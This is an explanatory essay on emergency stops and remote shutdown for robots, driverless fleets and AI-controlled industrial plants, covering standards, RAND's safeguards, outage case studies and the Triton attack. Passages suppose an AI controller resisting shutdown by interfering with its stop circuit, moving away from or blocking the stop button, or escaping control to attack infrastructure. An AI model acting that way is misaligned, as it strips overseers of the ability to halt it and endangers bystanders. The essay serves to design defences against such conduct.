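A wireless stop button has no wire to break, so it has to transmit constantly until someone presses it. The receiver stops the machine when the signal ends, so a flat battery, radio interference or walking out of range also stops it. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* advertises a wearable button whose commands are certified to SIL 3, a grade from a parallel set of standards that roughly matches the highest grade in ISO 13849-1. This certification gives little assurance about the finished robot if the manufacturer has wired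 the receiver to the AI's computer instead of the safety relay.

A simpler risk is that someone presses the wrong stop button. An early edition of ISO's emergency-stop standard (ISO, 1996) warned about confusing active and inactive buttons when pendants can be disconnected. Someone could also press a wireless button that belongs to a different robot, because it may look the same as the right one.

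### Performance levels, and why the button comes last

ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function from performance level a, the least reliable, to e. The grade depends mainly on how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. On average, level a allows up to one such failure in 10,000 hours, level b one in 100,000, level c one in about 330,000, level d one in a million, and level e one in ten million.

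To find the level a function needs, engineers ask how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues use the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. Its safety functions need level e because the knife can cause permanent injury, the operator's hands are constantly near it, and there is practically no chance of pulling them away in time.

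A single channel of reliable components can be enough for the lower levels. Higher levels generally need two channels and automatic checks that find a fault in one before the other fails.

A stop circuit with good reliability figures can still fail because of a poor design. Hauke and colleagues distinguish random failures, such as a worn contact, from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design, manufacture or use and remain until someone corrects the mistake. For example, if two ordinary PLCs share a power supply, one voltage surge could disable both, however reliable each is on its own. Hauke and colleagues see a major benefit in building the two channels from different technologies.

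Even an emergency stop with level e can be a poor way to protect people, because a person has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at one metre per second travels a metre before the stop begins. In ISO 13850, its standard on emergency stops, ISO calls the function a "complementary protective measure", and in the 1996 edition it used the term "backup measure". A light curtain triggers without a person having to act. The European Commission accordingly classes light curtains, scanners and pressure mats as protective devices, and requires an emergency stop in addition to them.

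ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the stop without first thinking about the consequences, so the designer must consider them in advance. For instance, the stop must not interfere with the release of trapped people.

These rules were written with fenced machines in mind, where the stop button is a back-up. A humanoid in a shop may have limits on its speed and force, but it has no fence or light curtain around it. People near it therefore depend on the stop button more than intended under the standard, and even a well-built button does not make up for the missing safeguards.

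### ThreeHalves and its published weak points

ThreeHalves, the Satyress rescue robot that drew wide attention in July 2026, has a stop mechanism that is more independent of software than those of most machines. According to The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, the robot has an emergency-stop button on its stomach, and air reservoirs in its chest and on its back control pin locks on all its joints. If the air pressure drops, the pins lock the joints. The company's graphics suggest that a person could trigger this by piercing a reservoir with a knife or a bullet.

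The locks work like a normally closed contact, except that a loss of air pressure, rather than current, triggers the stop. A leak, a burst hose or a deliberate puncture will trigger the pins without involving a computer. A company representative told The Debrief that no control software, whether autonomous or remotely operated, can be guaranteed never to have a problem. The locks can stop the robot from a distance without necessarily wrecking it.

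This safety system is still an unproven design. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* reports that two people are building the prototype as a side project and still have to develop its lower half. A commercial version is more than two years away. A person will operate the robot by joystick, and Satyress plans little autonomy beyond what keeps the machine from damaging itself, so ThreeHalves doesn't test whether the method works against an AI.

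Locked joints do not remove every hazard. Pictures of ThreeHalves show it holding a petrol chainsaw, and locking the arm would not by itself stop the saw's engine.

The stomach is also an awkward place for a button, since a bystander has to step within reach of the tools to press it. Rainbow Robotics puts the button on the rear of its four-legged RBQ and also offers a remote stop. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes. The University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* forbids users to physically restrain the university's robot dog. Untrained people should certainly not try to restrain a robot that weighs 240 pounds. Shooting at a robot is also dangerous, and ChinaTechNews points out that it may be illegal even if the robot is malfunctioning.

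Making a robot easy for strangers to stop also makes it easy to sabotage. A prankster could halt a delivery robot on a crossing, and a thief could immobilize it before taking it. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers "superpowers" for dangerous jobs* reports that some police have inquired about ThreeHalves. The problem would be worse if they bought it, because people confronted by a police robot may want to disable it, and the police would then have a reason to armour the reservoirs.

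For most robots, the stop button should be easy to reach, even if that leads to some unnecessary stops. These usually only waste time, but someone could die if nobody can reach the button. The European Commission similarly considers full collars to prevent accidental presses unacceptable in principle, though a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one is suitable. Security is better applied to the reset, so that anyone can stop the robot but only someone with a key can restart it. Where an abrupt stop could hurt someone, as with a robot carrying a patient, the public button can start a short controlled stop with a time limit enforced by hardware.

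### When the controller works against the switch

The standards behind these circuits cover random and systematic faults, but not a controller that acts against the switch. Feng and colleagues describe functional safety in the same terms and separate it from "behavioral safety", which covers hazards from an agent's own decisions. They call behavioral safety the least codified area. They add that this newer concern does not replace functional safety, so a robot with a well-behaved AI still needs its interlocks.

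Two contacts are much safer than one because they rarely fail at the same time. This holds only if the failures are independent, and a controller that was trying to keep the robot running could interfere with both. Experiments on shutdown resistance give some evidence of how likely this is, but a performance level does not account for it. A robot certified to level e has a very reliable switch, but its controller may still be able to interfere with that switch.

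An independent circuit removes the AI's easiest way to override a stop, because no signal from the AI can hold the circuit closed. But the robot can still interfere physically, deliberately or by accident. It can walk away from the person with the button, stand so that nobody can reach the button, or damage equipment with its arms.

A hardware speed limit helps against the first problem. People walk at about 1.6 metres per second, so they can catch up with a robot that cannot exceed 1 metre per second. The limit has to come from separate speed sensors and a safety controller, as in the inching example, because the AI could change a limit in its own software. Obstacles can also help. ThreeHalves has trouble with doorways partly because of the horns, and Satyress says larger ones would stop it from getting through at all.

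Manufacturers can keep a stop button within reach by fitting one on the robot's front and one on its back, and building owners can put more on the walls near the exits. A button that people wear is better, because the robot's position matters less. A Chinese humanoid once kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. An ordinary remote would have kept transmitting if it landed undamaged, but an enabling device would have stopped the robot as soon as the engineer lost hold of it.

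The safety relay and its wiring should be in a locked housing that the robot's arms cannot reach, preferably with mechanical end stops on the joints to keep the arms away. With fail-safe wiring, most damage will stop the robot, but some alterations will not, so people should seal the housing and check the seal.

These measures add little to a good stop circuit on a fenced arm. The enabling device and the worn button are the most valuable of them for a mobile robot with hands, because neither requires anyone to approach the machine. But like any button, each protects only the people around one robot.

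## Stopping and restricting robots at a distance

A stop button is little help when the robot is far away or when a thousand robots go wrong at once. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) look for ways to stop and restrict robots from a distance. Their central worry is that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control.

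An attacker who found a flaw in software that many robots share, or broke into the system that distributes updates, could take over all of them at once. Vermeer and colleagues count driverless cars and drones as well as household and business robots, and project that the number of these machines worldwide will far exceed the US government's civilian and military staff.

A lone criminal could use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone without going near them. An organised group could repeat such attacks as a terror campaign. In the worst case, a hostile state, or an AI that has escaped human control, would use many robots to attack infrastructure such as ports while driverless vehicles blocked the roads emergency services need.

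That worst case assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, in robots with good mobility, skilful hands and powerful onboard computers. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Lesser versions of the threat do not require AGI or skilful hands, as when driverless taxis in Wuhan obstructed the city's roads by standing still.

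### RAND's pyramid and its nine example policies

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards in a pyramid with three layers. The base is safe design. For example, a robot that can no longer do its job should move to a corner of the room, the roadside or a landing area and wait there. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, which consists of liability for manufacturers, safety standards and bans on the riskiest machines.

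A law that requires a shutdown receiver in every robot achieves little if a hijacker can switch the receiver off. The receiver therefore has to act through a stop circuit that the robot's own software cannot override.

The paper also lists nine example policies for mobile robots, all of which would need careful thought before adoption. Some limit what a robot can do, whoever controls it. Manufacturers could cap speed, torque and range of motion, so that a housekeeping robot moves slowly and a robot that lifts elderly people has a weak grip. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

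Vermeer and colleagues extend this idea through least functionality, a cybersecurity principle. A robot gets only the hardware and software its task requires, and the manufacturer has to justify anything more. A robot that doesn't need to handle objects should have no hands, because a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

Limits like these are probably the most dependable measures in the paper, provided they are in the hardware, because they work without a signal and even if nobody notices an attack. One limit Vermeer and colleagues suggest is leaving out the computing power that a large AI model needs, which would make the robot less useful to an attacker. However, such a robot may have to rely on a model in a data centre, and would then stop working whenever the network failed.

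Other policies control what can reach the robot's software. Under one, robots would accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorized charging station. This prevents an update from disrupting a task and makes hijacking by radio harder. But an urgent security fix would reach each robot only when it next charged. The policy also would not stop an update that an attacker had corrupted at its source, though operators could reduce that risk by updating a few robots first and watching them for a day.

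One further policy would keep AGI out of the software that controls robots and use narrower AI, specialized for navigation and the task at hand. Another would prevent AGI from writing or installing that software without human approval. Inspectors would need a workable definition of AGI to enforce these policies. Such a definition would be hard to write because some robots already use general-purpose models to plan tasks.

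The remaining policies concern wireless links. Vermeer and colleagues would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorized sources. They would also require an encrypted link through which people could steer a robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Each robot would carry a beacon that announces its location and status, as well as receivers for signals that keep it out of protected areas and signals that shut it down. Requiring these receivers creates some tension, since each one is another possible way in for a hijacker.

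For the shutdown itself, Vermeer and colleagues rank what a malfunctioning robot should do:

1. Avoid people.
2. Avoid critical infrastructure.
3. Move to a safe shutdown area and wait for repair.

A ground robot in a crowded square can often just stand still, but a drone has to come down somewhere. If it cannot land safely, it needs a place to crash where it will not kill anyone.

The ranking is sensible but incomplete. Under it, a failing drone that can reach either a small group of people or a fuel depot should head for the depot, although a fire there could kill many more people than the drone would. Somebody has to work out such cases in advance and put the answers on the drone's map. The ranking also assumes that the robot can still navigate and follow commands. If a hijacker controls the navigation software, a separate stop circuit can still halt the robot but cannot steer it to a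 safe place first.

### Bans, and doubts about them

Vermeer and colleagues' firmest proposal is to ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for all civilian uses. They also suggest that governments might ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, and perhaps large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing. They would keep even simple robots out of a few places, such as military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying or sabotage far outweighs the labour saved.

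Robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing for AGI are harder to regulate, because the same features make them both dangerous and valuable. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning them only in some sensitive settings, and concede that few restrictions, if any, would avoid economic costs. Governments and industry would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Inspectors would then have to look through a very large number of robots to find manufacturers that broke the ban, or that followed its wording but evaded its purpose.

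These doubts are a good reason to prefer measures that let people keep useful machines. A reliable remote stop is one such measure, and it can work in two ways.

### A command to stop, or a signal to carry on

If a stop command does not reach a machine, the machine keeps running. A loss-of-signal stop, like the wireless stop button, lets the machine run only while a transmitter keeps sending it permission, so people can stop the machine by switching the transmitter off.

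Someone who jams the radio link can block a stop command and keep a dangerous machine running. If the machine has a loss-of-signal stop, which halts it whenever the signal is lost, a jammer can halt it at will, so this method is fail-safe only where stopping is safe. A loss-of-signal stop also needs a transmitter that the AI cannot operate, and each signal must carry a time or serial number so that the machine ignores old recordings.

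The designer must choose how many missed signals should trigger the stop. If a signal is due every 0.1 seconds and the stop comes after three misses, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s covers

10 × 3 × 0.1 = 3 m

before it begins to brake. Braking at 3 m/s² takes about another 17 m.

Radio links lose messages even when nothing is wrong. Suppose that each signal has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The transmitter sends 864,000 signals a day, so the number of false stops is about

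864,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.9 a day.

Each additional miss the designer allows adds one metre to the distance and divides the number of false stops by 100. The last column of the table applies this to a fleet the size of Waymo's, assuming all the cars drive around the clock. Waymo has about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

| Misses before stopping | Distance before braking | False stops, one vehicle | False stops, 3,000 vehicles |
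|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 m | 0.9 a day | 2,600 a day |
| 4 | 4 m | One in about four months | 26 a day |
| 5 | 5 m | One in about 30 years | One every four days |
| 6 | 6 m | One in about 3,000 years | One a year |

For a single vehicle, allowing five misses seems an excellent tradeoff, because two extra metres turn a daily nuisance into something that will probably never happen, though a large fleet may need six.

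### When many vehicles lose the signal together

The calculation holds only if signal losses are independent, and on real roads they often are not. A vehicle loses every signal while it is in a tunnel, within range of a jammer or dependent on a failed mobile phone mast.

Suppose the vehicle still loses 1 per cent of its signals, but in ten-second gaps, one every 1,000 seconds. It now stops 86 times a day, whether the limit is three misses or five. To keep moving through the gaps, it would have to tolerate just over 100 misses, and it would then travel 100 m without a signal before braking. Raising the limit by a few misses therefore prevents stops caused by random losses, but not those caused by outages.

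Outages also affect many vehicles at once. When a mast fails, all the vehicles that depend on it stop within about a second of each other, whereas false stops from independent losses are scattered across the city and the day, and each blocks one lane briefly.

Something like this may have happened in Wuhan. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's systems than a failure of the driving software. About half an hour after one passenger's taxi stopped on an elevated road, the car played a recorded message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a "safe stop" mechanism had halted the cars without accounting for how so many stopping at once would affect traffic. Baidu had not confirmed a cause when these reports appeared. China suspended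 new licences for autonomous vehicles afterwards, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

A substation fire in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. KQED reports that more than 1,500 cars stood still for at least two minutes, and that roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62.

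Waymo's cars stopped without anyone sending them a stop command. Waymo does not attribute this to a lost signal, although Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. But a car that waits for an answer will stop when answers no longer arrive, much as it would under a rule to stop when it loses its signal.

The staffing had the same weakness as the false-stop calculation. Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators. If each of its 3,000 cars requested help once an hour, at unrelated times, and each answer took 30 seconds, an average of 25 operators would be busy. If 1,500 cars requested help at the same moment, all 70 operators would need almost 11 minutes to clear the queue. By then, many cars would have reached another dark junction.

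The telephone line for emergency services failed in the same way. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo has since updated its software so that the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. The update deals with power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because cars had got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

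A better loss-of-signal stop would respond in steps. A car could slow down after half a second without a signal and, after ten seconds without one, leave the traffic lane and park using only its onboard software. Zhu likewise argues that the taxis in Wuhan should have pulled over. However, a stepped response would give a hijacked car more time to do harm. A warehouse robot can stop as soon as it detects a problem, because standing still there rarely hurts anyone.

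### A fleet-wide switch is also a target

The main objection to remote stops is that a switch for a whole fleet is a target for attack. Somebody who gained control of it could block a city's roads, hold the operator to ransom or disable delivery robots and ambulances during a crisis. Even without an attacker, one mistaken command or software fault could stop the whole fleet. Vermeer and colleagues call for encrypting the link used for human control, but they do not discuss what happens if an attacker gets the keys.

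A fleet can have such a switch even if nobody meant to build one. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach one bus over the mobile network to update its software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it inoperable. The other bus, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, had no remote updates. ScandAsia reports that any change to its software required a physical connection, which is close to the rule that Vermeer and colleagues propose for robots.

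Yutong disputes the finding and calls remote control technically impossible, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It says it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. Ruter's evidence is stronger on which systems the connection can reach, because it examined an actual bus. Yutong's assurances mostly concern how it uses the connection, which a transport authority cannot check from the outside.

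According to Bus-News, the bus had only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter could cut it off by removing the SIM card. Ruter is also adding a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff can inspect them before they reach the bus. It warns that later buses will be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely integrated.

The Norwegian case weakens the objection to fleet-wide stops. Many fleets already have an update channel that could disable every vehicle, so refusing to build a dedicated stop does not remove the danger. A separate channel that can only stop vehicles is also less useful to an attacker than an update channel, which could be used to change how the vehicles drive. The stop channel still needs protection, and there are four main ways to provide it.

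An operator can sign each stop command with a secret key, and every robot checks the signature with a matching public key to reject commands from outsiders. The public key can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who takes one robot apart cannot use its key to command the others. Signing does not protect against a thief who has the secret key or an employee who misuses it.

**Several key holders.** The system can require more than one person to approve a fleet-wide stop. Suppose that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any given key in a year, and that each key holder is out of reach in 10 per cent of emergencies:

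| Who must approve | Chance of a malicious stop in a year | Chance that nobody can order a stop when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only key holder | 1% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring any two of three keys is better than requiring a single key on both counts, while requiring all three makes the stop too unreliable. The figures again assume the keys are independent, but if all three are on the same company's network, one break-in could expose them all. Finding a second person also takes time, so one key holder acting alone should be able to stop a single robot or a small group.

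A false stop command does less damage if the fleet stops in stages. If a fleet of 3,000 cars stops at 150 a minute, and staff cancel a false command after two minutes, only 300 cars will have stopped. The delay has to be built into the cars' receivers, because an attacker who controlled the server could remove a delay set there.

In San Francisco, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so the order in which they move matters. A staged stop takes 20 minutes in the example above, and hijacked cars would keep driving in the meantime. Staged stops therefore suit power cuts, storms and doubts about new software. For a hijacking, the key holders also need an immediate stop, even though it will leave some cars in bad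 places.

**Local override.** Someone beside the machine should be able to stop, move or disconnect it when the remote link fails or an unauthorized person gains control of it. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

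An override works on one machine at a time, so it cannot clear 1,500 cars quickly. A thief or hijacker can also use it to restart a vehicle that was stopped for good reason. Releasing a remotely stopped vehicle should therefore require a key, as resetting an ordinary stop circuit does.

### Current rules on geofencing and drone identification

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle must not cross. Since 1 July 2026, California has let police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers order driverless cars out of an area during an emergency by sending the manufacturer a geofencing message. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the state's vehicle code as published by FindLaw.

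The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the area. A car at 10 m/s can cover 1.2 km in that time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and the department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule.

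Vermeer and colleagues suggest a more direct method, a transmitter at the scene that signals nearby robots to keep away. This would be faster and would not depend on a company's staff, but unless the signals were signed, a prankster with a similar transmitter could also drive robots away. California's method lets the company check who is asking, but it works only if the company can handle the message, which Waymo could not reliably do on the night of the power cut.

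The same law requires manufacturers to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, through a remote operator who can immobilize the car or move it as an official directs. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it and receive training.

Regulators can also impose a keep-out zone that lasts much longer. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had entered construction zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A ban on all freeways is crude, but software can obey it more easily than a ban on construction zones, because freeways are on the map and a car has to recognize a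 new construction zone when it gets there.

Another California law, signed in September 2026 and taking effect on 1 July 2028, addresses fleet-wide failures. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a manufacturer will have to tell local authorities immediately where its affected vehicles are and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. It will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at the same time. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

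The law excuses manufacturers from the duty to respond immediately when a wider telecommunications failure outside their control cuts off the cars. This is fair to manufacturers, but remote help is also least likely to work during such a failure. The cars will then depend on their onboard software and on whoever can physically reach them.

The United States already requires drones to have something like the status beacon that Vermeer and colleagues propose. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Remote identification of unmanned aircraft* (2021), aircraft over 0.55 lb (250 g) must broadcast their position, altitude and speed, the operator's location, and a serial number or session code, according to the drone website RotatePilot. GAO, the US government's audit office, noted in April 2026 that the FAA had shown police an application that displays registration data for drones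 flying nearby.

Remote identification helps police find the person flying a drone, who can then land it. It is less useful for an autonomous drone with no operator nearby, and a criminal can fly one that does not broadcast its identity. The FAA has drafted a rule that would set protected boundaries around critical infrastructure, according to Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies*. Such a boundary makes it easier to prosecute an intruder, but a drone will turn back only if its operator complies or its software enforces the boundary.

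## Taking AI out of control of factories and utilities

A robot arm or a driverless car can come to rest within seconds. A chemical plant cannot, because its reactions continue after the power goes off. Consider a reactor that holds 10 tonnes of liquid at 85 °C. The reaction gives off 500 kW of heat, which cooling water carries away. If it takes 2 kJ to warm a kilogram of the liquid by one degree and the cooling stops, the temperature rises by

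500 / (10,000 × 2) = 0.025 °C per second,

or 1.5 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so the first ten degrees take almost five minutes, the next ten about two and a half, and the ten after that little more than one. Someone who cut the site's electricity to stop a misbehaving AI would also stop the cooling pumps.

Utilities have similar problems. Just after shutdown, a nuclear reactor still produces about 6 per cent of its full heat, or 180 MW for a 3,000 MW reactor, so operators have to keep cooling it. A gas-fired station is easier to shut down, but a grid has to match supply to demand every second, so suddenly losing a large station can black out distant towns. When a waterworks stops pumping, pressure falls in the mains, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, and hospitals and fire hydrants run short of water.

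*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications. It also notes that AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure can spread in either direction.

### Removing the AI or shutting down the process

Operators of an AI-controlled factory or utility need two separate off-switches. One takes control away from the AI while the process continues under ordinary controllers or by hand. The other shuts down the process itself, in a planned sequence that can take hours.

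Operators need separate controls for disconnecting the AI and for shutting down the plant. If the AI is giving strange commands but the plant is operating normally, they should disconnect the AI and keep the plant running. If the temperature is climbing towards a dangerous level, the process has to stop, whatever the cause. If a single button did both, operators would hesitate to press it, because an unnecessary shutdown can halt production for days and restarting a plant is one of the riskier things its staff do.

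Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. They cite the safety instrumented system, which is separate from the normal controls and automatically shuts down an industrial process when a hazardous condition appears, as an established kind of kill switch. It is a good precedent for stopping a process but a poor one for removing an AI, because it reacts to measurements such as temperature and pressure. An AI that slowly ruined the product or wore out the pumps within normal limits would never trigger it.

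Operators should have a separate switch on their desk for removing the AI from control. It should physically cut the connection that carries the AI's commands to the plant's controllers. The AI can still receive data, which may help people work out what went wrong.

### Four layers of protection

Process engineers protect a plant in layers, each meant to work if the one before it fails.

Basic process control runs the plant from minute to minute. For example, a sensor measures the temperature, and a controller adjusts a cooling valve to keep it near a target. An AI can help by choosing better targets. It should send only the target and leave the valve to the ordinary controller, which then keeps working if the AI stops.

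If the process drifts too far, an alarm prompts an operator to act. This layer depends on operators taking alarms seriously, and they may stop if an AI adds many false ones. Suppose an AI checks a pump once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1 per cent of checks. It would raise about 14 false alarms a day, or 430 a month. If the pump really fails once a month, operators have to find one true alarm among more than 400 false ones.

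The safety instrumented system acts automatically, using its own sensors, logic and valves. It normally does nothing until a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and then it trips, meaning it puts the process into its safe state. How likely it is to fail when needed depends partly on how often people test it.

The last layer is mechanical. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes it open, and a bursting disc breaks when the pressure gets too high. Neither needs electricity or software. But a relief valve may release hot or toxic material, and it does not protect against hazards that do not raise the pressure. It may also have an isolating valve beneath it for maintenance, which staff should lock open so that no motor, and hence no AI, can close it.

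The table shows where an AI should be able to write commands, with limits for the reactor described above.

| Layer | Limit in the example | What the AI may do | What the AI must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic process control | Target between 75 and 85 °C | Propose a target | Change the permitted range or the controller's program |
| Operator alarm | 90 °C | Add warnings of its own | Silence an alarm or move its limit |
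| Safety instrumented system | 95 °C | Request a trip | Change the logic, bypass a sensor or reset a trip |
| Relief valve | The pressure reached at about 110 °C | Nothing | Operate any valve that could isolate it |

This fits the main official guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six allied countries. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies expect predictive models to run close to the machinery, including small ones inside local controllers, and large language models to run mostly in business networks. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

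CISA also prefers that plants push data out to an AI without giving it a persistent connection back in. That is enough for an AI that only advises, but one that sets targets needs an inbound connection. This should be as narrow as possible, such as a gateway that accepts one number and discards everything else.

### An AI that sets a reactor's temperature

Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80 °C, and the AI is allowed to adjust the target temperature to get more product from the same ingredients. The process controller accepts only targets between 75 and 85 °C and changes the target by at most 0.5 °C a minute. Both limits are in the controller, where the AI cannot edit them.

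One day a faulty data feed leads the AI to request 97 °C. The controller rejects the request, keeps the last accepted target and alerts the operator. After three rejections in a row, it disconnects the AI and holds the reactor at 80 °C. The plant runs slightly less efficiently but loses no production.

The hard limits have to be safe in combination. A temperature of 85 °C may be safe at the normal feed rate but not at the maximum one, so an AI that sets both can reach a dangerous state without breaking either limit. Engineers have to check combinations of the highest and lowest permitted values, and often the values in between, or have the controller lower the temperature limit as the feed rate rises.

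Limits on the AI also do nothing about a faulty instrument. Suppose the AI has properly chosen 85 °C, but the controller's temperature sensor has drifted and reads 10 °C low. The controller reduces the cooling until the sensor reads 85 °C, when the liquid is really at 95 °C. The alarm uses the same sensor and stays silent. The safety instrumented system has three temperature sensors of its own, and two of them now show 95 °C, which is enough for a trip:

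1. The safety system cuts the current to two valves. Springs close the feed valve and open the cooling valve fully.
2. It signals the process controller, which switches to manual and drops the AI's authority. The AI receives a message that the plant has tripped.
3. The operators watch the temperature fall, compare the sensors and find the one that has drifted.
4. After a technician replaces it, someone resets the safety system with a key at its panel.
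5. The operators restart the reactor by hand and then hand it to the ordinary controller, at 80 °C.
6. Once the process is steady, they may reconnect the AI. Its target starts at the current temperature so that the reconnection causes no jump.

If the cooling pump fails instead, opening the cooling valve does little, so the safety system also needs a pressurised tank of a chemical that stops the reaction. Starting from 85 °C, the reactor reaches the alarm limit in just under three minutes. An operator then has about two minutes to respond before the reactor reaches the trip limit, and the safety system has about three more before the relief valve opens.

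Raising the AI's upper limit to 89 °C might let the plant make more product, but it would leave less time to respond to a pump failure. The alarm would sound within half a minute, and the trip would come after two and a half minutes instead of almost five.

### Triton, an attack on a safety system

In 2017 attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety instrumented system. They planted malware, later named Triton, meant to let them change how the safety controllers behaved. It was the first publicly known malware built to attack a safety instrumented system. When an internal check failed, the controllers shut down part of the plant. Staff had blamed a similar shutdown two months earlier on an equipment fault, but after the second one investigators found the malware. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 US prosecutors announced charges against an employee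 of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

The plant had a separate safety system, with its own controllers and logic, but engineers could reprogram those controllers from a computer that the attackers could reach over the network. The controllers also had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. An outsider can therefore reprogram a safety system in some cases even when it was designed to be separate.

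An AI that helps engineers maintain a plant could gain the same access as the programming computer, perhaps because someone finds it convenient to let the AI update every controller from one place. Staff can guard against this inexpensively by keeping the key in the locked position, removing it from the panel, and having an alarm sound in the control room whenever anyone turns it. They can also connect the programming computer only for planned work, with a second person present.

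The attack also shows why failing safe matters. The malware's fault stopped the plant because the controllers were built to shut down when they detected an internal disagreement. If they had been built to keep running, the attackers might have had time to correct their mistake.

### Four modes of human oversight

The layers determine what an AI can do to a process. They leave open how closely people should supervise it within those limits. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of oversight for embodied AI in critical infrastructure:

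- **Fully automated:** the AI acts without routine human involvement, inside preset safety limits. This suits tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, for which people are too slow.
- **Human on the loop:** the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it or take over.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI cannot act until a person approves.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals, limits and rules, and decide what to do in a crisis.

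They then assign these modes to groups of sectors.

| Sector | Routine work | Emergencies and decisions with serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command |
| Water, wastewater and digital networks | On the loop | In the loop if safety or service is at stake |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic and ethically sensitive choices |
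| Food and farming | On the loop | In the loop if failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments | Fully automated or on the loop | In command for choices about the whole mission |

The assignments are based on a reading of the literature, not on trials, and they mostly concern inspection robots, drones and vehicles. When a robot misjudges a crack in a pipe, its supervisor has time to look again, but the reactor's operators have two minutes. A sector is therefore too broad a category for choosing a mode.

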